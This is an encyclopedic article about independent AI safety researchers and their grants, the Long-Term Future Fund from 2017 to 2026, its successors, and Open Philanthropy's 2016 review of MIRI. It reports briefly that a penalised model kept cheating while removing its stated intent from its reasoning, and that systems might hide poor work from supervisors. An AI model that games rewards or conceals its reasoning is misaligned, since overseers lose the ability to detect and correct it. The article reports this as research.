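# Independent and grant-funded AI safety researchers and their conceptual research agendas

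## Who independent AI safety researchers are and how their grants work

An independent AI safety researcher studies how to make advanced AI safe without holding a job at an AI company, a university or a research organisation. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, defines AI safety roughly as technical work to keep future AI systems from having large harmful effects that nobody intended. Most independent researchers live on a grant or a training stipend. The grants are small, typically between a few thousand and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and pay one person or a small team for some months. Many came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which ran on donations from 2017 until it closed in 2026. The researchers mostly publish their work as posts on two linked websites, the discussion site LessWrong and the more selective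 Alignment Forum.

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), by the former data scientist John Wentworth, describes the occupation to people who might want it. Wentworth was 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year and chose his own research problems. He used "independent" to mean self-employed and, usually, without a standard agenda to follow. He distinguished such researchers from people who are self-employed on paper but work under a mentor.

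### Boundary cases

A trainee on a stipend has no employer and so counts as independent, though a mentor often supplies the topic. David Reber, for example, received $3,273 in 2021 to extend Michael Cohen's design for a cautious AI agent, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report. Cohen was a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and Reber planned to work with him at AI Safety Camp, a training programme.

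The founder of a one-person nonprofit is formally its employee, but this makes little difference to the research. The founder still counts as independent as long as nobody else directs the work. There can be good legal reasons to set up such a nonprofit. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing manager listed grants to individuals among those that caused legal complications for the charity behind the fund.

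PhD students fall outside the definition because a university gives them a supervisor, a degree and usually an income. The LTFF still funded many of them, so a count of small grants to individuals overstates the number of independent researchers. One anonymous Oxford student with a stipend of £15,000 a year received $41,869 towards his third and fourth years, for expenses such as home office equipment and a cleaning service. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, estimated that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra productive hours a week. Another student, Amon Elders, received $250,000 for a whole doctorate.

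A researcher who is paid by an institute for half the week and by a grant for the rest is independent for half their time. Grants can also cover a smaller share of someone's time. A Long-Term Future Fund list of borderline grants, with details fictionalised to protect applicants, includes $6,000 for a person with a full-time industry job to do interpretability research at weekends.

### Alignment and the kinds of research on it

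AI alignment is the problem of getting a capable AI system to pursue what people intend. Developers train a modern system, a neural network, by adjusting its parameters until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. A system can score well for the wrong reasons. For example, a system trained for the approval of human raters may learn to please them instead of learning to be right. People can often catch this in a weak system. If the system is more capable than its supervisors, they may be unable to tell good work from work that only looks good, and the system might have reasons to hide the difference. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and how to state it.

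*Agent foundations* is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and abstractions are. Its results should hold for any sufficiently capable AI, however engineers build it. One question is how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory does not answer this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Alex Altair, who works in the area, argued in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the field is neither quite mathematics, where a theorem can be valid without describing anything real, nor quite science, where a theory starts from an observed phenomenon it has to explain.

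Agent foundations is one kind of *conceptual research*, in which researchers define problems, build theory or analyse arguments with few or no experiments on large models. Much conceptual research uses little mathematics. An example is the question of whether and when training a system to do well at one objective could produce a system that internally pursues a different one.

*Interpretability* means explaining a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A researcher might ask whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation that produced its answer. To find out, the researcher traces which internal features are active, changes some of them and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

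*Empirical alignment research* consists of experiments on existing models, mainly language models, to make them safer or measure their risks. In one 2025 experiment, penalising a model for writing down an intention to cheat removed those statements from its written reasoning, but the model continued to cheat.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses that experiment as one of his examples in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* to separate empirical from conceptual work. He classifies research by how its results can be checked, regardless of the skill it required. Relativity took enormous conceptual skill, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so by his definition it is not conceptual research. Conceptual research is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, and Carlsmith thinks humans have a rather weak record at this. He counts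 interpretability as empirical.

Agent foundations is hard to classify by this test. Any competent mathematician can check a proof about idealised agents, but people still disagree about whether studying idealised agents helps anyone understand real AI systems, which is why Carlsmith lists such work as conceptual. This also makes the work harder for grantmakers to evaluate, because they can check whether an experimental result replicated but may have no comparable way to assess a new definition of agency for years.

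### The path of a small grant

The path usually starts with unpaid writing. Wentworth posted on LessWrong while he still had a job, left the job in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted could get a grant in a few months. The application took him about a day, and the decision came about a month later.

It could be that short because the evidence lay elsewhere. Wentworth passed on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who had also helped to launch the Alignment Forum. An applicant for alignment research normally needed one of the following:

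- an application that by itself showed a grasp of the alignment problem and a real strategy, which was rare
- a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted
- public writing that showed the same grasp, typically posts and comments on LessWrong

Wentworth expected most newcomers to enter the field through their public writing. He advised them to explain there what the field's most important problems are and how they plan to solve them. He guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly explain both got funded. This was one successful applicant's impression, written when the fund was complaining that it had too few good projects.

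In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund reported a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who had asked for a year's support to work on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to have a goal. Shimi had finished a PhD in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and had written several posts on the Alignment Forum. Gleave, a fund manager, liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness. He doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but thought the attempt could reveal hidden assumptions. Gleave also noted that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations, and said he didn't know their field well enough to judge them himself.

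Gleave set a high bar for long independent projects because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He was reassured by Shimi's research training, his wish to join an organisation eventually, and about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hubinger was a guest manager at the fund that round and did not take part in the vote.

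Other grants depended more on the person than on the plan. Habryka found David Manheim's project, a group effort to map how different risks from AI arise, rather vague and was unsure of its value. He recommended $80,000 anyway, because he still trusted Manheim's sense of what was worth doing and thought his collaborators were promising. None of the managers knew Marc-Everin Carauleanu well, but Hubinger found his proposed study of how altruism evolved in humans exciting on his *inside view*, grantmakers' term for their own judgement of whether a direction is promising. Carauleanu had asked for only $2,491, which made the grant slightly easier to justify.

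A stipend commonly covers six to twelve months. Adam Shimi's $60,000 paid for a year, while on the later fictionalised list the same sum pays for six months of work on deception in language models. In return, the funder gets mostly public writing. About five months after his grant, Shimi proposed his own division of the field in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021). The post drew ten comments on the Alignment Forum, five by Shimi and five by two other people.

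When a grant ends, the researcher applies for another, finds a job or leaves the field. Tegan McCaslin, who studied what animal brains and evolution might imply for AI forecasting, received $80,401 in her third LTFF grant for independent research. The guest manager Daniel Eth judged her application mainly by the work from her first two grants, a report comparing primate and bird brains and a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning. He thought the questions were important but the data were limited. He also noted that researchers who work alone for several years get little feedback, may drift away from questions that matter to the field, and may produce good work that goes unread because no organisation circulates it. Eth saw no drift in McCaslin's research, but he thought it had received less attention than it deserved and suggested that she post more of it unfinished.

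Individuals can still apply for grants like these. In August 2026, EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, opened a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million to start. The fund takes applications from individuals at any time. Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, also allows grants to individuals. It expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

### What the Alignment Forum does in place of a journal

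According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The LessWrong team runs the Alignment Forum and LessWrong on one database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from August 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and could promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. To become a member, a person needed several existing members to be keen on their work; working on alignment professionally was not enough. Anyone else could submit a post, which appeared on LessWrong immediately. They received a decision about the Forum within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the post was rejected. In the thread *How does one get invited to the alignment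 forum*, an administrator admitted that for a while nobody had been actively promoting posts or adding members.

Comments after publication take the place of referee reports. Votes give each post a score, and votes from Alignment Forum members also count toward a separate Alignment Forum score. Once a year, LessWrong users also reassess older posts, spending two weeks nominating them, a month writing reviews and two more weeks voting on which proved most valuable.

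Posting on a forum appeals to independent researchers because it is free and fast, requires no affiliation, and reaches grantmakers. Wentworth also thought it suited the state of the field. He argued that alignment has no shared framework, much like optics before Newton, when every author had to rebuild the subject. A newcomer with no stake in an existing agenda may find a better framework, but must then work hard to explain it to people who think in other terms, and a forum is a good place to do that.

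Research posted on forums often gets little expert review. Wentworth noted that experienced researchers ignore most posts they do not find promising, partly because there are too many to read. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, complained that forums lack quality certification and institutional standing, and that fashion can steer attention to the wrong work. They were recruiting for a competing venue, so some salesmanship is to be expected, but the ten comments on Shimi's post fit their description. Their Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper because, they argue, only the most popular online work now gets deep expert scrutiny. The journal began inviting papers in 2026 and lists agent foundations among the topics it wants. A Forum post also counts for little in university hiring, which makes it harder for independent researchers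 to move into academia later.

### Why these topics?

Many of the best-known independent researchers worked on agent foundations, other conceptual questions, or interpretability in its early years. The simplest explanation is that funders wanted this work and paid for it. If so, researchers' topics should change when a funder's views change, and rejected applicants should have been working on other topics.

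Cost could produce the same pattern even if no one had a preference. A theorist needs a salary and a laptop, but a $60,000 stipend does not buy the computing power needed for experiments on large models. Independents may also have chosen work that others were neglecting. MacKinlay and Riedel say that machine learning conferences serve foundational work poorly, and a researcher with no employer is free to take up work that conferences and companies pass over.

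New researchers also get ideas from earlier ones. The Forum grew out of a site devoted to agent foundations, and in 2021 its recommended reading list still began with *Embedded Agency*, a series by two MIRI researchers. One newcomer later commented there that it was the first alignment research he had tried to read, because it was first on the list.

Selection is the hardest of these to rule out. People who enjoy open-ended theory may be the ones who choose to work alone, and they would then have picked similar problems under any funder. Researchers who become well known through a forum are also selected for writing things its readers like. In a poll of 34 early users, new theory of the kind done at MIRI scored 4.4 out of 5 for interest and new machine learning work scored 4.2, but the gap is too small to be conclusive. The careers of Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Turner, and the early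 history of one interpretability method, are better evidence because each shows whether the topic or the money came first.

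## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) opened the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017 as one of several donation funds under the name EA Funds. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and this fund served donors who thought the answer was protecting humanity's long-term future. A small committee chose what to support with their pooled donations. By the time it closed in August 2026, the fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was a little over $40,000, enough to pay one researcher for perhaps six months to a year.

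### From established organisations to individuals

In its first two rounds, under Nick Beckstead, the fund gave mostly to established organisations and published little of its reasoning, according to Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). A new committee that included Oliver Habryka took over in 2018. It made more grants, took more risk and explained its decisions at length, and some readers fiercely criticised its choices.

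The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grants worth $875,150. MIRI and two other organisations still received $250,000 between them, but nearly all the rest went to named individuals. Three of these people got $30,000 each for what the fund called deconfusion research, meaning work to clear up muddled concepts:

- Nikhil Kunapuli looked to biology for better concepts of safety. Most mutations kill neither the organism nor its ecosystem, and he wanted to know how such complicated systems can explore new forms so safely.
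- Anand Srinivasan's project was a framework for proving what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. AlphaGo, for instance, can only "think" about positions on a Go board, so it has no way to represent a plan to seize power.
- David Girardo wanted to find the basic building blocks of hierarchical abstractions, using category theory and other branches of mathematics.

Alex Zhu, a fund manager who had co-founded a software company with Srinivasan, recommended all three. He found their directions promising and said he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. The fund left MIRI researchers to assess the quality of the work. It gave another $30,000 to Alex Turner, then a PhD student, for a thesis with "Limited Agent Foundations" in its working title. The four grants made up about 14% of the round's money.

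Daniel Demski received $30,000 for agent foundations research in late 2019, in the same round as John Wentworth's first grant. He had attended MIRI's summer programmes in 2017 and 2018. Habryka recommended him because several researchers were excited about the ideas he developed there and people at MIRI spoke well of him.

Demski planned to finish a joint paper on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The usual theory starts with probabilities for how the world might be and utilities for how good each outcome is, and tells the agent to pick the action with the highest expected utility. Demski and his collaborators wanted to derive the probabilities and utilities from weaker assumptions. Their argument had three steps:

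1. Assume that the agent has preferences among its actions in each possible world taken separately. If these satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of consistency conditions, utilities can represent them.
2. Rule out any choice if another does at least as well in every world and better in at least one.
3. Apply a version of the complete class theorem. Roughly, this says that any choice still standing is the best one under some assignment of probabilities to the worlds.

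Suppose it will either rain or stay dry. Action A is worth 10 in rain and 0 in dry weather, B is worth 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather, and C is worth 4 either way. Neither A nor B beats C in both kinds of weather. But an agent that tosses a coin between A and B can expect 5 in each, so it should never choose C. If it then prefers A to B, it acts as though rain were more likely than not, although nobody gave it a probability. Demski thought the theorem supplied so much of the argument that the paper could drop one or more of the axioms.

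Demski's paper grew out of discussions at MIRI's 2018 summer programme, so its topic predated the funding. His grant and Wentworth's made up $60,000 of the round's $471,000, or about 13%. Other recipients included a therapist, a group in the British Parliament and a note-taking app. The fund was willing to pay for agent foundations, but spent most of its money on other things.

In the comments on Habryka's report, a reader asked why the fund made so few large or repeated grants. A manager replied that Open Philanthropy and other big funders concentrated on organisations, which left small and early projects short of money. He also saw some merit in an argument by Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer of AI safety charities. Larks had written that donors could judge well-known organisations for themselves and gave to the fund to reach projects they could not find on their own.

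### How the managers decided

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers worked part-time. When the fund closed, its last head, Caleb Parikh, explained that the people judging grants were meant to spend most of their time doing the kind of work they hoped to fund. In spring 2021 the fund had three regular managers and three guest managers. Habryka ran LessWrong, Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI, and the chair, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy.

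One manager usually investigated an application by reading the applicant's work and talking to the applicant and people who knew them. The managers then discussed and scored the proposal. Wentworth's 2021 application, for example, got the maximum score from four of the six managers. Some managers disliked an early version of the voting because it favoured grants that everybody thought vaguely good over grants that somebody was excited about. Habryka's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes the managers' choices as recommendations to CEA, which still had to check that each grant was legal and practical.

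The field was so small that managers often knew the applicants. Managers with a conflict of interest did not vote, as when Gleave and Habryka stayed out of the vote on Daniel Filan's application for money for his AI safety podcast. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave $33,000 to an anonymous researcher in 2021, it asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who was not a manager, to look at the grant. Grantees saw the public write-ups before publication, which may have softened some of the write-ups, but they still contained frank doubts.

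The managers relied heavily on references for theoretical work. Habryka later backed Vanessa Kosoy largely because other people vouched for her, and Turner despite disagreeing with his research direction. Hubinger had mixed feelings about David Reber's plan to build a demonstration of Michael Cohen's cautious agent. He recommended it partly because he thought researchers with a good record, such as Cohen, should have "a sort of tenure" and be free to follow ideas that funders did not find convincing. Established researchers could therefore choose their topics fairly freely, while newcomers needed a manager or a trusted referee to like their idea. In agent foundations, that referee often worked at MIRI.

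### The managers' doubts about working alone

In the fund's May 2021 report, Adam Gleave set a high bar for people working in isolation, and Daniel Eth warned about drift, weak feedback and unread work. Eth included these warnings in the write-up of Tegan McCaslin's grant partly to help other long-term independent researchers. He considered drift the biggest danger because it can leave research with almost no value. He also worried that weak feedback can harm a particular project and keep the researcher from getting better at research.

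Eth still supported the grant. McCaslin's questions required a good deal of judgement, and he suspected that many academics would dismiss such work as too speculative. Few academics had the right mix of disciplines. Working alone was risky, but a university might not have let her study the question at all.

Gleave raised a different problem with changing topics later when he wrote about a PhD student. He called research directions "sticky" because teams tend to hire people who have already done similar work. If he is right, an early grant can influence what someone studies long after the money runs out.

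These were judgements from experience. The managers gave no figures for how often independent researchers drifted, stalled or went unread.

### Sempere's evaluation of the early grants

Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher and forecaster, tried to find out what had become of the grants from November 2018 and April 2019 at least two years after they were made. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient and compared what he found with what the grant was for. He kept the searches short, hoping to get most of the value for a fraction of the effort. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

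| How the grant turned out | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| About as expected | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Somewhat disappointing | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 (13%) | 3 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |
| All evaluated grants | $803,650 | 23 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, but they account for only about 40% of the money. Excluding the six grants that left too little information to judge, the success rate is 11 out of 17, or 65%. Sempere put it at 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that was supposed to take risks. People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to fare much better.

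The six grants with little information were not necessarily failures. When Sempere followed up on some of the quieter grantees, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard to understand. Videos are easier to assess in a quick search than a half-finished theory of abstraction, because they have public view counts. One of Sempere's two public examples is Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000.

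The evaluation reveals very little about conceptual research. It covered grants of all kinds, including a community centre in Moscow, and Sempere kept most of the individual ratings private to spare the grantees. Even if he rated Kunapuli, Srinivasan, Girardo and Turner, outsiders can't tell where they fall in the table, and four people would be too few to generalise from. It was also much easier for him to see whether someone had written something than whether the ideas were right.

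### Growth and the collapse of FTX

The fund grew quickly after 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* (2021) that it had replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications and received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund received two more large grants at the end of the year, and in *December 2021* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021) it said it expected to depend mainly on large funders from then on. It also shortened its write-ups because it was making more grants and its managers had little time, so outsiders can learn less about why it made many of its later grants.

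*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the sixteen months from January 2022. In that period the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000. It accepted 50% of the applications it evaluated properly and 37.4% of all applications, which implies it turned away about a quarter after only a brief look. Half of applicants heard back within 29 days.

Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and the fund was trying to become more independent. As a temporary measure, Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Despite this dependence, the fund supported agent foundations research. In the same period, it approved $100,000 to pay half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half.

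FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founders had been among the largest donors to the causes the LTFF supported, so many projects lost money they had counted on. The fund raised its bar for grants at the end of the year. Bergal attributed this to a fall in the total funding available for work on the long-term future, and estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022. She did not name FTX as the cause, but the timing fits and her colleagues discussed the company's collapse in the same report. Linchuan Zhang reconsidered a $200,000 grant to a forecasting start-up, writing that such a sum was now arguably much more costly than a year before.

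Demand kept rising as money ran short. The fund received 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Some of the new applicants may have lost other funding, but applications had already doubled before FTX failed, and public interest in AI was growing. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had passed its new, higher bar.

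The crash also made Habryka rethink the size of stipends. He had been setting them at about 30% below what the person could earn in industry. He thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. He wanted to pay enough to keep talented people from taking industry jobs, but not so much that the fund attracted people looking for an easy income with little supervision. After FTX collapsed, he was undecided about whether to cut stipends sharply, which would help the fund survive another shock but would mean losing some good researchers.

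As a result, independent researchers faced more competition for less money, whatever their topic. Bergal did not break the totals down by type of research, so it is unclear whether the higher bar affected theorists more than experimentalists.

### Why the fund closed

Parikh announced the closure in August 2026. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, at the same time. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page dates the launch to 11 August.

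The field had changed since 2017, when few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026 several funders ran large programmes for technical research and career changes, and staff at AI companies were expected to give away billions of dollars. Parikh thought the field lacked people who could spot important ideas that others had missed, more than it lacked time to read applications. He believed full-time grantmakers rarely develop this skill because they spend too little time on research or on building organisations. He and his colleagues also had other work they considered more valuable.

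Another reason was that some of the grants that excited Parikh most were legally difficult for CEA to make, including grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he found that CEA's constraints were affecting which grants he would even consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

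In 2019 the fund's managers recommended $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout among people trying to reduce large-scale risks. CEA turned the grant down because it did not meet the legal requirements for paying an individual. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined that too because it fell outside the fund's usual scope, and a private donor eventually funded it.

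Parikh decided against handing the fund to new managers because he thought its reputation rested on the judgement of particular people. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund.

Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the head of the platform that would handle much of the money. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader welcomed the waiver but said the larger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving out the money.

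### Lightcone Commons and the S-process

In Lightcone Commons, several funders each keep control of their own money and an algorithm works out who pays for what, so no committee has to agree on a grant. The method is called the S-process, short for "simulation process", because participants can try out many ways of delegating their decisions before they commit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes an earlier version, in which evaluators stated how valuable additional money would be for each applicant.

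Habryka (2026) gives two rules in *Lightcone Commons*. Funders pay first for what they value most, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

Suppose Anna has $200,000 to give and Ben has $100,000. Both rank the same theorist first, but Anna would give the theorist at most $30,000, while Ben would give up to $60,000.

- They share the first $30,000 two to one, so Anna pays $20,000 and Ben pays $10,000.
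- Ben pays the next $30,000 alone.
- The theorist receives $60,000. Anna has $180,000 left for the next projects on her list, and Ben has $60,000.

If Anna lost interest, the theorist would still get $60,000, but Ben would pay all of it and have only $40,000 left for other projects. If Ben lost interest, the theorist would get $30,000.

A funder who does not know the field can rank evaluators instead of projects. The funder might follow one evaluator's recommendations until the next seems no better than a second evaluator's top choice, then divide the remaining money between the two evaluators' recommendations. Evaluators do not have to read every application and can keep to the subjects they know. They receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3%.

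Under this system, one enthusiast with enough money can fund a project, and nobody can veto it. That should help unusual theoretical work that a committee might find only acceptable, but it also removes a check on bad ideas. Two of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came from MIRI. Evaluators' views matter only as far as funders choose to follow them, and Habryka personally selects any evaluator whom a funder does not bring along. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who was one of the evaluators, said he thought the system could be gamed to some extent, but not without other people noticing.

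Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other funders matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, planned to give about $5 million. Applications closed in late August 2026, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on the round. It plans a new round every three months. Researchers who cannot wait may get money from a "direct grantor", who has a budget for immediate grants. If the project wins an award in the next round, the first part of that award refills the grantor's budget.

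### The Transformative AI Fund

The Transformative AI Fund is closer in form to the LTFF. It takes applications at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. But it has full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at another foundation, and Parikh advises him.

The new fund emphasises starting organisations. Lundin expects a lot of money to reach AI safety soon and doubts that the field has enough organisations to use it well. He argues that fellowships, courses and training grants already help people enter the field, but that there is much less support for founding organisations. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens.

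Individuals remain eligible, and EA Funds and CEA are trying to simplify the legal side of paying them. A theorist who wants a year's salary to think about abstraction can apply, but fits the fund's main argument less well than someone who plans to hire five people. The fund's grants will show how much that matters. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists the fund without recommending it, because the charity evaluator has not assessed it yet. Lundin has promised quarterly reports on what the fund supports and why, with the first due before the end of 2026.

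## Open Philanthropy and MIRI: the largest funder's doubts about agent foundations

The Long-Term Future Fund often relied on MIRI researchers to judge theoretical work. MIRI came to depend on Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which was one of the fund's main donors and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's agent foundations research in 2016 and doubted that it would help much, but it awarded MIRI more than $14 million over the next four years.

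Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It spent years publicising the risks of AI and building a community around them. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to full-time technical research.

### An agent inside its own world

Most theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who sees the game through a screen and acts on it through a controller. The player is not part of the game and could in principle work out what every sequence of button presses would do. One such agent is AIXI, an idealised design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it can't appear in any of the environments it considers.

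A real AI system is part of the world it acts on and smaller than that world, so it can't model the world completely. It may also have to reason about copies of itself or changes to its own workings. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) called such an agent "embedded" and surveyed the problems with applying standard theories to it.

Their central example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money and knows its own source code. Its program searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks foolproof, yet with enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5:

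1. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".
2. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
3. P is then true. The first half holds because the agent gets $5. The second half holds because logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
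5. So there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

More thinking does not correct the mistake, because every step is valid. Ordinary probability theory also fails here, because an agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that event a probability of zero, and calculating what would happen if it did means dividing by zero. People pick up the $10 without difficulty, but Demski and Garrabrant knew of no general account of how to reason about an action one won't take.

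Predicting other agents raises a related problem. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to predict the other by running the other's program, neither ever finishes, because each program contains a simulation of the other. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano solved this with *reflective oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult it, and it answers at random where any fixed answer would be wrong.

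For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program's own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and in this borderline case the oracle may give either answer.

Agents with such an oracle can predict one another consistently, but they need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. MIRI worked separately on reasoners that have limited computing power and don't know all those consequences. After seeing many digits of pi, such a reasoner should think a distant digit is as likely to be 5 as 3, even without a proof. Its probabilities for two claims that can't both be true should also never add up to more than 100%. The simplest methods for meeting these two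 requirements were incompatible. *Logical induction*, a method MIRI developed in 2016, meets both. It treats probabilities as betting odds and, roughly, requires that nobody limited to quick calculations could make unlimited money by betting against them.

MIRI did not expect engineers to run these algorithms. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Nate Soares (2016), then MIRI's director, described the approach as imagining how to design a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for the obstacles that would remain. He thought people were unlikely to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

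### The 2016 review

MIRI gave Open Philanthropy five recent results that it considered among its best. The selection favored work by newer staff at the funder's request, because the funder wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four results concerned uncertainty about logical statements, and one concerned systems that reason about themselves. The five included an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy and an early version of logical induction.

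Two groups of people assessed the work:

- Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, judged both its quality and its relevance to AI risk. Two of them read each of the four written papers.
- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student judged its technical quality. Each paper went to two of them, except for one that went to a single reviewer because experts on its subject were hard to find.

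MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. But the outside reviewer of one paper thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Another reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but wrote that the authors had "no real computer science sensibilities".

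The advisers were more sceptical about relevance, and generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with little potential compared with other research it might fund. It called its judgement of the agenda's potential particularly tentative.

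Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Staff thought they could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. They decided against zero partly because MIRI had worked on the problem when almost nobody else did, few people were qualified to judge its research, and other funders were unlikely to step in if the sceptics were wrong. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. The grant was partly meant to reward MIRI for its early writing on AI alignment and to compensate it for the time its staff had spent on the review.

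MIRI had warned beforehand that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made progress, unless they could spend much more time on the work. For one of the papers, Soares had estimated a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would respond with "meh" and a 20% chance of "good". If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about its progress. But researchers who were making no progress could have given the same warning, and Open Philanthropy saw no better way to check.

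Soares agreed with many of the criticisms of individual papers and attributed the remaining dispute to two disagreements. He thought aligning a very capable AI without a principled theory of its reasoning would be harder than the advisers expected. He was also more optimistic than they were that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. Neither disagreement was about the quality of the mathematics, so better papers alone would not have settled the dispute.

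### Larger grants despite the doubts

Open Philanthropy made four grants for MIRI's general support between 2016 and 2020, worth $14.6 million in total.

| Year | Amount | Period | What determined the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgement after the review |
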